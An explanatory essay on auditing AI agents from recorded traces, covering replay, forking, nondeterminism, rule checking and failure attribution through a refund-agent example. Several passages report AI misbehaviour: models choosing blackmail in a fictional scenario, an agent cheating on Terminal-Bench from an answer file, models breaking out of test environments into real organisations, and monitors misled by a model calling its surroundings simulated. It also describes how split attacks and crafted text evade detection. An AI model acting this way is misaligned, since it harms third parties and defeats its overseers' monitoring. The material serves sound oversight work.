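The stored model responses that a harness uses to decide new cases can also be used to rebuild the run they came from. The compliance officer can step through the refund run, stop just before the payment, and start a new version without the account note. The officer can use each operation to answer a different question about the agent, but people often confuse the answers.

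### Rebuilding the state from events

Replays depend on event sourcing, the pattern of computing a system's state from its log. To find the refund case's state at any moment, the software starts with an empty case and applies the recorded events in order up to that point. A simplified version of the refund run has six events.

| Event | State after the event |
|---|---|
| 1. The customer asks for a refund | The prompt contains the instructions and the message |
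| 2. The order system returns the order | The prompt also contains £180 and 41 days |
| 3. The harness fetches the policy | The prompt also contains version 7 of the policy |
| 4. The harness fetches the account | The prompt also contains the note about a long-standing customer |
| 5. The model requests a refund | A £180 refund is waiting for the permission check |
| 6. The payment service confirms | The refund has gone out |

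To see what information the agent had when it chose the refund, the officer applies the first four events and stops. An ordinary database couldn't show this because it keeps only the latest state, in which the refund has already gone out.

Srinivasan points out in *Stateless Decision Memory for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) that settlement systems, double-entry ledgers and insurance claim histories already work this way. So does Temporal, a program that companies use to run long business processes. It saves every step in an append-only history and replays that history after a crash to get back to where it was. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) attributes Temporal's exact replay to deterministic workflow code, which always takes the same steps given the same inputs. An agent is not deterministic in this way, because its model may give different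 answers to the same prompt.

### How ActiveGraph replays a run

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, gets around this by recording the model's responses. The paper presents ActiveGraph, an open-source system for running agents that treats the event log as the only authoritative record. ActiveGraph logs the agent's goal, its rules, its tool calls, the model's responses and the content it produces as events. Each event has an identifier, a type, a time, the component that produced it and a pointer to the event that caused it, if any.

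The software uses the log to build a graph of objects and the links between them. Pieces of code called behaviours run when the graph changes. In the paper's example, which researches companies for an investor, adding a company to the graph triggers a behaviour that prompts a model for research questions. The questions become new events, which trigger the behaviours that look for answers.

When a behaviour calls a model, ActiveGraph stores the response under a hash of the entire request. During a replay, the behaviour rebuilds its request, and ActiveGraph finds the matching hash and returns the stored response instead of calling the model again. The rest of the code must produce the same results each time it runs, so a behaviour must not read the clock, draw random numbers or contact outside services except through ActiveGraph's own functions.

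That rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose the shop's harness calculates the time since delivery from the current date. On 3 March it writes "41 days" into the prompt, but in a replay on 24 March it writes "62 days". The new prompt has a different hash, so no stored response matches it.

In permissive mode, the default for loading a run, ActiveGraph makes a new model call when it finds no match and adds the result to the new run as new events. The officer could then be reading new model output about a 62-day return, mixed in with the original records from 3 March. An audit should use strict mode, which compares each event with the recorded one and stops with an error at the first difference.

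ActiveGraph can also fork a run, which copies the original events up to a chosen point and then continues live with a separate log. If somebody forks a 200-step run to change a setting at step 150, the software reuses the stored responses for the earlier steps instead of calling the model again. It can then list the objects and links that differ between the two runs.

Nakajima demonstrates the system on three fictional companies. The run produced 671 events, 93 objects and 76 links, using 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produced a byte-for-byte identical log. But all the model and tool responses came from files supplied with the software, not from a live model. The identical logs therefore show only that the code around the model is deterministic. Nakajima likewise writes that replay is deterministic but running the agent for the first time is not.

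### What other replay tools do differently

A replay can also go wrong when an agent sends the same request twice. If the model answered A the first time and B the second, a store with one response per key would return the same answer both times. *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the manual for the agent coordination tool Bernstein, describes how the tool keeps both responses and returns them in their recorded order. A third request counts as an error. Bernstein also stops by default when it finds no matching response. It makes live calls only if a user turns them on, and it logs a warning for each one.

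Both systems need support from the agent's code. agrepl instead records at the network layer, through a proxy between the agent and every outside service, so it works with agents written in any language. However, the proxy cannot record anything that doesn't cross the network, such as the harness reading the clock. The tool's code repository (Taiwrash, *agrepl*) describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution." *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports that agrepl reproduced all 250 test replays exactly, with no outgoing network traffic.

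### Replay, re-execution and forks on the refund

| Operation | What runs live | What it tests | For the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The harness only | Whether the record is complete and the harness deterministic | Do the recorded responses lead to the same £180 request? |
| Re-execution | The model, on the recorded prompt | What the model does now | How often does it choose a refund today? |
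| Fork with one changed input | Everything after the change | Whether that input mattered | What does the agent do without the account note? |

To replay the refund, the officer needs harness version 3.4, five model responses and four tool results. The harness builds the opening prompt, takes the model's request for the order from the log, returns the recorded order, and continues this way to the closing message. No money moves, because the payment confirmation also comes from the log. If the account lookup is missing from the log, the replay stops there. If somebody has updated the harness since March, the prompts it builds may no longer match the originals.

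A replay can succeed even when the recorded responses are false. If the log contains a wrong delivery date, the replay reproduces it. Someone who changed a model response and every later entry that depended on it could also produce a log that replays without error. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes a way to verify agents' actions, describes replay fidelity as internal consistency under the recorded context and makes no claim about the outside world.

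A replay alone can answer some "what if" questions. *Faramesh* (2026), a permission system for agents, can re-evaluate an old request under a new policy without running the agent's reasoning again. If the officer replayed the £180 request with a refund limit of £150, the permission check would deny it. The replay can't show what the agent would have done next, because the log contains no model response to a denial. The agent might have escalated or offered a partial refund. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) likewise states that a replay supports an alternative decision only if the recorded outputs cover everything that decision depends on.

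To re-execute the decision, the officer sends the saved prompt from record 4 to the live model, perhaps 20 times. Suppose the model chooses a refund 14 times, escalates 5 times and refuses once. The escalations show that the shop can't rely on this agent to treat such cases alike. They give no reason to doubt the record of 3 March, because a model that usually refunds will sometimes escalate.

The replay must use the saved prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial that also uses a customer-support agent handling refunds as its running example, separates variation in the model's output from variation in its input. If the harness fetched the order again on 24 March, the record would show that the customer had already had a refund. The model would probably refuse, and the officer would learn nothing about the original decision.

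To test the effect of the account note, the officer forks the run after event 3. The harness returns the account without the note, and the model continues from there. Everything after the fork is live, so the officer must replace the payment tool with a simulated one, or the customer may receive another £180.

### Why a live model's answers vary

A rented model does not reliably give the same output for the same input, even at temperature zero. Srinivasan tested this on an agent for loan and insurance decisions. The agent keeps every document and message in an append-only log. When it has to decide, it makes a single model call at temperature zero to turn the log into a structured summary of the facts, the reasoning and the relevant rules. This design is meant to let a lender reconstruct a refusal if a regulator asks about it six months later.

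Srinivasan ran that call ten times on each of five cases, using Claude Haiku 4.5 with a fixed seed, and hashed the results. These were live calls, so they were re-executions, although the paper calls them "replays". On each of the three large cases, which had about 27,000 characters of input, all ten summaries differed, but their first 200 characters were the same. On each of the two small cases, the ten runs produced six distinct summaries.

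A hash changes as much for a moved comma as for a wrong loan amount, and the study did not test whether the different summaries would lead to different decisions. The results are good evidence that nobody can expect an exact copy, but they don't show how often a customer would get a different answer. Srinivasan also argues that making one model call per decision allows less variation than an older design, which rewrites its summary after every event. That makes sense in principle, but the test does not settle it, because the older design gave nine distinct summaries on one small case and five on the other.

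Part of the variation comes from server load, which Willison identified as the main cause. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the effect to the serving software, which chooses among small programs called kernels based partly on batch size. Two kernels can round the same sum differently. When the researchers changed only the load on SGLang, a popular program for serving open models, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5%.

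According to studies reviewed in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the type and number of processors and the precision of the arithmetic also matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across processors and batch sizes and found that those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. A return after 90 days with no account note might therefore get the same refusal every time, but the borderline refund, at 70%, falls in the range where small numerical differences have the most effect.

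Some newer models don't offer temperature zero. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the model ignores the setting, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is allowed. Fixing the random number generator's seed helps where a provider permits it, but Microsoft's *reproducible output* page says answers can still vary when the seed and the system configuration identifier are both the same.

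### When the provider changes something

The model may also have changed between the original run and the rerun, especially if the record contains only a general name for it. In its *Changelog* for 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced an update to the model behind one such name, "chat-latest", and promised regular updates.

A replay that uses the exact same model name can still differ from the original run, because the software around the model may have changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding product worse in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug then cleared it again on every later turn. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. It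 had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

A team that ran a case in Claude Code on 3 March and again on 24 March would therefore have got less reasoning by default on the second run, from a model with the same name. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, the service through which a company's own harness calls the model directly. A company that needs an audit trail therefore has a reason to run its own harness and record every setting, including the amount of reasoning.

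Bernstein tries to record such changes when the provider reports them, for example when the provider shortens a long conversation on its own servers. If Bernstein cannot observe these changes for a given provider, it notes that in the log. An auditor can then distinguish a run with no changes from one where changes could have gone undetected. Replay doesn't need this information because it uses the old responses, but the officer needs it to interpret a re-execution.

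### How far deterministic inference has come

Companies that run an open model on their own machines can remove much of the variation. vLLM and SGLang, the two best-known serving programs, both have modes meant to make a request's output independent of the other requests in its batch. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The same model, setup, prompt and starting sampler state must produce bit-for-bit identical scores for possible next tokens, however the server schedules the work.

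Four configurations of the existing modes were tested on two small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, three matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test.

In one of those tests, the researchers had a model write a response token by token, then gave it the finished text to read in one pass and compared the scores. An auditor checking a recorded response would naturally use the second method because it is faster. With one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode, the scores matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons with either model, so the auditor could find discrepancies in an accurate record. Different scores can still produce the same words, though, and Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a bug.

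Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they have a computer-checked proof for much of its design. It is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang. Speed has been the main obstacle to determinism in general. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring determinism could cut a server's output by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown. On two larger models, their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

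These results make it realistic for a bank or hospital with its own servers to repeat a decision exactly. They don't yet help a shop that rents a closed model, unless its provider adopts the same methods. Exact repetition has limited value for judging the agent. A deterministic model that issues a refund for a given prompt will do so every time, but it might have escalated the case if the customer had written "Hello" instead of "Hi".

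### One fork is one sample

Suppose the officer forks the refund run without the account note and the agent escalates. That result alone doesn't show that the note caused the refund. If the model refunds 70% of the time with or without the note, a fork without it will still end in something other than a refund 30% of the time.

The officer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and clear a note that had a large effect. If the note raises the chance of a refund from 40% to 70%, a single fork without it will still produce a refund 40% of the time, and the officer would then wrongly conclude that the note made no difference.

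The quantity the officer wants is a difference between two probabilities:

`effect of the note = P(refund | note) - P(refund | no note)`

To estimate the note's effect, the officer has to run many forks without the note and many with it. The forks with the note are needed because the original run is only one sample. Nakajima describes the differences between a fork and its parent as a consequence of the change at the fork. That claim is too strong when a live model is involved, since a fork with no change could also differ from its parent.

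In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems, all using the same model at temperature zero. When they reran a task from the beginning, it failed in the same way 68% of the time. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and let the agents continue live from there, the figure rose to 81%. In one case, three attempts with identical histories gave three different wrong answers.

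Successes were no more stable. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. If an engineer changes a prompt and the next run succeeds, there is therefore little reason to credit the change. In one example, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. They never obtained the weather data, but in an unguided rerun they still gave the accepted answer of 30%, which they said was based on general historical patterns.

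Some of the remaining variation came from outside the model. For example, Wikipedia's servers returned a page in one original run but rejected the request in the replay because they had received too many requests. An AI judge decided whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its judgments suggests that it was wrong roughly 3% to 7% of the time, which is too little to explain the results.

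Luan and colleagues also forked each of the 536 runs once at a point that looked suspicious, with an instruction to correct the problem, and 20% then succeeded. Of the forks made at a random point, 4% succeeded. The comparison across runs shows that the targeted corrections worked better on average, although no single success proves that its correction was responsible.

### Resampling the model's reasoning

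The same method works inside a single model response, if the auditor can read the reasoning and make the model continue from partway through it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one piece of reasoning can't support any causal claim, because the model could have written many others. They took reasoning in which four open models decided to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. They had the model continue 100 times from each sentence and compared the outcomes with and without that sentence's meaning.

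Macar and colleagues found that deleting a sentence in a fork may have little effect, because the model often writes the same idea again a few lines later. If the officer deletes "This is a valued customer, so an exception seems fair" but leaves the account note in the prompt, the model will probably write something similar again. The researchers therefore resampled until the idea stopped appearing, and only then measured the effect.

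Inserting a sentence is also unreliable. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero on average. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled from the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning itself. If an officer types "I should check with staff" into the agent's reasoning and nothing changes, this mainly shows that the model ignores text that doesn't fit its own reasoning.

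The point at which a run is forked also affects the result. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers then moved part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, even though that reasoning never mentioned the hint. A fork that removes the account note but keeps reasoning written after the model read it would therefore underestimate the note's influence, so the officer should fork the refund run after event 3, before the note arrives.

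Resampling one case this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Macar and colleagues used less per case when they studied how a model decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, continued each one once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified, for example, tended to make the model more likely to say no. A shop with hundreds of late returns on file could similarly fork each case once with the account note and once without it. This would estimate the average effect of such notes across its customers, which may be more useful to the shop than a precise estimate for the £180 refund alone.

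## Finding rule breaches and faults in recorded runs

Forks and re-executions need a live model, but an auditor needs only the record to check whether the agent followed a written rule. If the shop tells its agent to look up an order before refunding it, the auditor can see whether the trace of the £180 refund contains that lookup before the payment.

### Rules about order and content

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what must happen before or after something else. In simplified form, the shop's rule is

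`for every order x: no refund(x) until lookup(x)`

To check that the agent looked up each order before refunding it, a program reads the trace from the beginning and keeps a list of the orders the agent has looked up. At each refund, the program reports a breach if that order isn't on the list. The program doesn't use a model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

A rule can also concern content. For example, the agent may refund an order only if it arrived within the last 30 days. The table applies both rules to four short runs. The first is the £180 refund, and the others are invented for comparison.

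| Recorded steps | Order checked before refund | Refund within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 5512 (41 days), refund 5512 | Kept | Broken |
| Refund 5512, look up order 5512 (12 days) | Broken | Kept |
| Look up order 5519 (12 days), refund 5512 | Broken | Unknown |
| Look up order 5512 (41 days), escalate | Kept | Kept |

The compliance officer can therefore establish that the agent broke the 30-day rule without knowing whether the account note influenced the agent. The third run shows why the rule must include the order number, since looking up any order would otherwise be enough.

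The fourth run passes both rules only because it has no refund to check. An agent that never issued a refund would have a perfect record, so an auditor should also report how many runs each rule applied to. If a lookup is hidden inside a script, the program can also report a breach that didn't happen.

Some rules can't be judged until the run is over. For example, an agent that must email the customer after a refund can do so at any point before it stops. But the lookup rule can be checked just before each payment, so the harness could also use it to block a payment that breaks the rule.

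### Two runs with the same answer

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026) applies temporal logic to agents' tool calls. It illustrates the approach with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs had the same prompt and the same final answer, but in one the agent searched the code, opened a file and looked through it, while in the other it answered without retrieving anything.

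They set three rules: search before answering, open a file, and mention only names that appeared in a tool's output. The first run followed all three and the second broke all three. A test that checks only the final answer would give both runs the same score.

They then gave seven models a set of procedures to follow with simple arithmetic tools. Every model did worst at calling the tools in the required order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on sequence, at 69%, but got only 43% of the answers right. An auditor therefore can't infer from a model's correct answers that it followed the required sequence, or the reverse.

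Some breaches in this test would not matter in practice. The rules came from one reference run per task, and models sometimes sent several calls together when the procedure required them one at a time. This is safe for two lookups, but not for a lookup and a refund, because the refund would be issued before the model received the lookup result.

A second experiment shows that a run can satisfy a rule without doing anything useful. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where to find particular functions in 16 code repositories. The two larger models were right about half the time, but almost none of their correct answers relied only on names that a tool had returned. When the prompt told them to answer only from retrieved evidence, more runs passed that check, but most of the extra passes were refusals, which contain no names to check.

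### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

Writing the rules by hand takes time and knowledge of the business. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. It then uses further model calls to check whether a trace complies. One rule it extracted for an airline was "refund must follow verification."

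The AgentPex tests covered 424 recorded conversations from simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score for the outcome, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. This figure overstates the problem, because the most common breach, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, often did no harm. It occurred in 128 of all 140 Claude runs. More seriously, o4-mini changed a customer's account seven times without first doing a required identity check.

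A model's verdict is less reliable than a program's. The researchers checked 13 reported breaches by hand and found no false alarms, but they checked only two verdicts of compliance, too few to estimate reliably how many breaches AgentPex misses. One of ten extracted rules was also missing its condition. If the shop's 30-day rule were missing the words "unless the goods are faulty", AgentPex would report legitimate refunds as breaches.

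AgentPex also generates an expected plan and lowers the agent's score for departing from it. In one run, the agent lost marks because it didn't look up two bookings again after cancelling them. An auditor should keep such findings separate from breaches of rules that the company wrote.

The checks cost about two cents per run, so a company could afford to check every run. For the shop, I would use an ordinary program to check dates, amounts and the order of calls, and a model only for rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on promising a refund before staff approve it.

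### Naming the step that caused a failure

Rule breaches do not always explain why a run failed, because a run can fail without breaking any written rule and some breaches are harmless. Engineers who want to repair an agent therefore look for the step that made the run fail, which researchers call failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first well-known test of how well a method identifies the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and step responsible, which took about 84 hours in total. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgments and settled those by discussion.

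The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best average scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the shorter runs, GPT-4o picked the right step less often than random guessing would (19%) when it read the whole log at once. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

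*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of finding and classifying every error in a trace. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors, many of them minor, such as bad formatting. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the location and the type of error right. It scored 18.3% on research questions and 5.0% on programming tasks, which had longer traces. Three of the eight models couldn't process the programming traces.

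Models have improved a good deal since then. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested current models on Who&When for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short runs, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 39.3%, on the long runs, which average 29 steps. Every score on the long runs is a multiple of 1/28, so the test probably used only 28 of them. One more correct answer would then add 3.6 points, so the ranking of the top models means little.

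*CatchBench*, a set of tests for auditing agents, reports similar results on 126 Who&When runs. GPT-5.5 did best of eleven models, naming the right step 45.2% of the time, against 11.9% for random guessing. When the models could name three steps, GPT-5.5 included the right one in 66.7% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 75.4%. Current models can thus help an investigator decide where to look first, but their single best guess is wrong too often to justify disciplining a supplier or rewriting a policy.

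Other methods use a model's internal activations as it processes the trace. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. For one of these, Qwen 7B, the best prompt identified the right step in 14.3% of short runs, and the classifier did so in 47.6%. They conclude that the model contains information about the fault that doesn't appear in its answer. Some of the classifier's accuracy may instead come from its labelled training examples.

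*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains on internal activations, using about 2,500 successful and failed runs. It beat the strongest alternative tested by 5.65 percentage points on the short Who&When runs and 9.19 on the long ones. Either approach requires a model whose internals the auditor can access, but this does not have to be the model that ran the agent.

### Why the first wrong step need not be the cause

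Who&When looks for a "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, because the first mistake in a run may be unrelated to the failure. If the shop's agent had begun by mistyping the order number, received an error and tried again with the right one, that mistake would have had nothing to do with the refund. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

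The decisive step can also look reasonable when the agent takes it. Jin and colleagues point out that its consequences may appear only several steps later. In the refund run, opening the customer's account broke no rule, but it brought the note about a valued customer into the prompt. Someone who searches only for steps that look wrong would miss that step.

The definition is harder to apply than it seems. Zhang and colleagues imagine that the later steps are also corrected, whereas Jin and colleagues define the test as rerunning the system from the corrected step. A live rerun depends partly on chance, so one rerun can't show whether a step was decisive.

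Correcting one mistake at a time can also miss two mistakes that each lead to the same result. Suppose the agent looks up the wrong order, which arrived 12 days ago, and would also misread the account note as permission to ignore the time limit. If someone corrects only the lookup, the agent sees that the right order arrived 41 days ago but pays anyway because of the note. It also pays if someone corrects only its reading of the note, because it still sees 12 days. Neither correction alone prevents the refund, so neither mistake is decisive, but the shop needs to fix both.

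Reviewers may also disagree about the cause. One might blame the decision to open the account, another the payment, and a third the shop's instructions for not explaining what loyal customers are entitled to. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations. It compared models' answers with a range of expert views and found that models did well when sampled several times. Some of the low scores on Who&When may therefore arise because it accepts only one step as correct. For the refund, the officer would do better to list the plausible steps and test each with repeated forks.

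### Searching many runs at once

Some breaches don't appear in any single run. If the shop limits how many exceptions the agent may make in a week, for example, somebody has to count them across runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, describe a more dangerous case, in which someone asks in separate conversations for the parts of a ransomware attack, such as a script that encrypts files and a web page that demands payment from their owner.

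Their tool, Meerkat, released in April 2026, first groups similar traces into clusters. An AI agent then receives the rule in plain English, explores the clusters and compares traces that might belong together. It gives each trace a score and lists any sets of traces that together appear to break the rule.

The researchers compared Meerkat with a monitor that reads one trace at a time, two monitors designed for attacks spread across traces, and an agent that searches without clusters. The table shows some results for cyberattacks split into six harmless-looking requests. The score is average precision, which is 1 if the six traces rank above all the others. A random ranking would score about 0.05 on the smaller sets and 0.01 on the larger ones.

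| Traces in the set | Model | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | One trace at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.30 | 0.14 | Not reported |

Stein and colleagues report eight tests of this kind, four of them on biological misuse. Another method beat Meerkat in four of the eight, so their figures don't support their claim that it consistently improves on the alternatives. On the larger biological sets, Meerkat scored only 0.14 and 0.02. The results show that reading traces one at a time works badly when the evidence is spread out, but not that clustering is the best remedy.

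A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that such sets contain nothing to find. On one hard case, Meerkat succeeded in one of ten attempts at the lowest reasoning setting and five of ten at the highest. An attacker who knows how the clustering works can make detection harder. The researchers added specially chosen text to each harmful trace, which scattered the traces across clusters and cut the score from 0.10 to 0.01.

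Meerkat's most convincing result comes from real records of the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of agents that work at a computer's command line. The entry reported a pass rate of 81.8%. Stein and colleagues searched its 364 passing traces and confirmed cheating in nine. The entry's harness had loaded a file of guidance into the agent's prompt, and for at least two tasks the file contained the answer. In one run, the agent did its own research, read the file, submitted the answer it found there and then checked that answer against the same file.

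Wherever a trace mentioned the file, the researchers replaced the entry's result with that of the next-best entry using the same model. The pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would put the entry in 14th place. This correction is probably too harsh, because 110 traces mentioned the file and in many of them the agent seems to have received only ordinary advice from it. The nine confirmed cases are well supported, though, and each is visible in a single trace.

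A search like this can also begin with a sample, as long as any pattern found there is then checked against all the traces. In Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues' *Insights Generator* (2026), some agents read a few traces and propose patterns, and others test each pattern against every trace. The officer could read twenty late refunds, notice that several followed an account note, and then count how often late returns with and without such a note ended in a refund.

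### How much of the archive a search covers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems while attempting a simulated hacking exercise.

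The evidence had been in the transcripts since as early as April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Once the company started looking, it found all three incidents by the next day.

But Anthropic later explained that the AI agent it had used to search for the transcripts missed a set of relevant runs with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which predated the other three.

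Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The July review missed the January run because its transcript was never selected, so a better reviewer would not have helped. The second search greatly reduced the risk of leaving out a relevant transcript, but its first stage could still have discarded one. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four cases are too few to estimate how many the filter would miss.

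A model's written reasoning can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the incidents, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this claim as true. A reviewer should therefore also judge the tool calls and their results without the model's commentary.

The shop's list of runs to search should come from somewhere other than the search tool. The officer could list every refund from the payment provider's records and every model call from the model provider's bill, then match them to traces. If 50,000 runs took place and the archive has readable traces for 49,500, the officer should report that 500 went unchecked.

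The officer should also sample the runs that the first filter rejects. Suppose the filter rejects 49,000 runs, and the officer reads 300 of them at random and finds no breach. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 1% of the rejected runs, or about 490, could still contain a breach.

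## How far traces can show that an agent is consistent

The compliance officer can establish from the record alone that the agent broke the 30-day rule. A customer who returned a £180 order after 41 days and got no refund will ask why the agent refunded another customer in the same position. Traces can help show whether an agent is consistent, but how much they help depends on what people mean by "consistent" and how many traces they have.

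### Four meanings of "consistent"

| Meaning | What would show a failure | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The record agrees with itself | The order record in the prompt has 41 days and a later entry has 21 | One |
| The agent repeats its decision | The same prompt leads to a refund in one run and an escalation in another | At least two, with the same input |
| The agent treats like cases alike | Two customers whose cases differ only in their names get different decisions | At least two, with different inputs |
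| The agent acts the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching | The agent reads the policy during tests and skips it in live service | Runs in both conditions |

A single trace can show only whether the record is internally consistent. Hash chains and replays test the same thing, so a vendor who advertises "consistent traces" may be making no claim about the agent's decisions.

A deterministic agent makes the same decision every time it gets the same input, but it may still treat like cases differently. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a guide to testing financial agents, lists success across repeated runs and consistency across equivalent inputs as separate measures.

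To test whether an agent treats like cases alike, somebody has to decide which differences matter. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, write a similar requirement for agents that handle private information. Adapted to the shop, it is

`if relevant(x) = relevant(y), then decision(x) = decision(y)`

Here x and y are two cases, and relevant(x) contains the facts that the policy allows to count. Refunding a loyal customer and refusing a new one is a breach unless the policy allows loyalty to count. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these facts can take substantial human judgment, and the shop can't settle the choice by collecting more traces.

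Conduct under observation is the hardest to test, because the agent may recognise the test. Xu (2026) notes in *The Oversight Gap* that a system aware of being tested can behave well for the test, so a good result does not show how it behaves elsewhere. Xu classes conduct under observation as a property that takes two runs to judge, but does not measure it. The officer could compare test runs with live ones, but live cases usually differ from test cases in other ways.

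### Properties of one run and properties of many

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes properties that can be checked one run at a time from those that can't. It defines a trace property, the first kind, as a set of allowed traces. A system has the property if every one of its runs is in the set, so an auditor can judge each run separately. One example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. The shop's rule that the agent must look up an order before refunding it is also a trace property.

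A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which collections of runs are allowed, so a run that is acceptable in one collection may be unacceptable in another. For example, a service contract might require an average response time under one second across all runs. A three-second run is then acceptable only if the others are fast enough to keep the average under one second.

Clarkson and Schneider also define "observational determinism", which means that if two runs start out looking the same to an ordinary user, they must keep looking the same. The shop could adopt a weaker version, in which any two runs with the same prompt must end in the same decision. If the agent breaks this rule, two runs are enough to prove it. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule 2-safety, or k-safety if k runs are enough. But no number of matching runs proves that the agent keeps the rule, because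 the next run could differ.

They also prove that a k-safety rule for one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety rule for k copies of the system running side by side. An auditor can therefore check a pair of traces for different decisions with the same kind of simple program that checks one trace for a missing lookup. But the program must receive both traces together, and most monitoring software reads traces one at a time.

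A rule about rates is harder to test. Suppose the shop requires the agent to refund at least 95% of faulty goods. Even after ten wrong refusals in a row, enough later refunds could bring the rate back to 95%. No finite set of runs can refute such a rule with certainty, so the auditor has to use statistics.

### One refund trace fits two agents

One trace of the £180 refund can't show whether the agent would refund the same case every time. Suppose, as before, that the agent, which we'll call Agent A, has a 70% chance of refunding this case, a 25% chance of escalating it and a 5% chance of refusing it.

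1. Build Agent B from the same model, with one addition inside the provider's service. If the model chooses anything other than a refund at this point, the service discards the response and samples again. Agent B therefore refunds this case every time.
2. Take any refund trace that Agent A can produce, down to the last word. Agent B can produce it too, because the service passes refunds on unchanged.
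3. Anyone who reads that trace sees exactly the same text whichever agent produced it, so they have no basis for giving different verdicts.
4. The verdict "consistent" is wrong if the trace came from Agent A, and "inconsistent" is wrong if it came from Agent B.

Pandey and colleagues make the same kind of argument about agents that may leak private information. For any single observation, they construct a safe agent and a leaking agent that could both have produced it. They also show that a monitor that reads one trace at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any breach of their rule. A single run is always consistent with itself, so to detect a breach the monitor would have to flag a run that is acceptable on its own.

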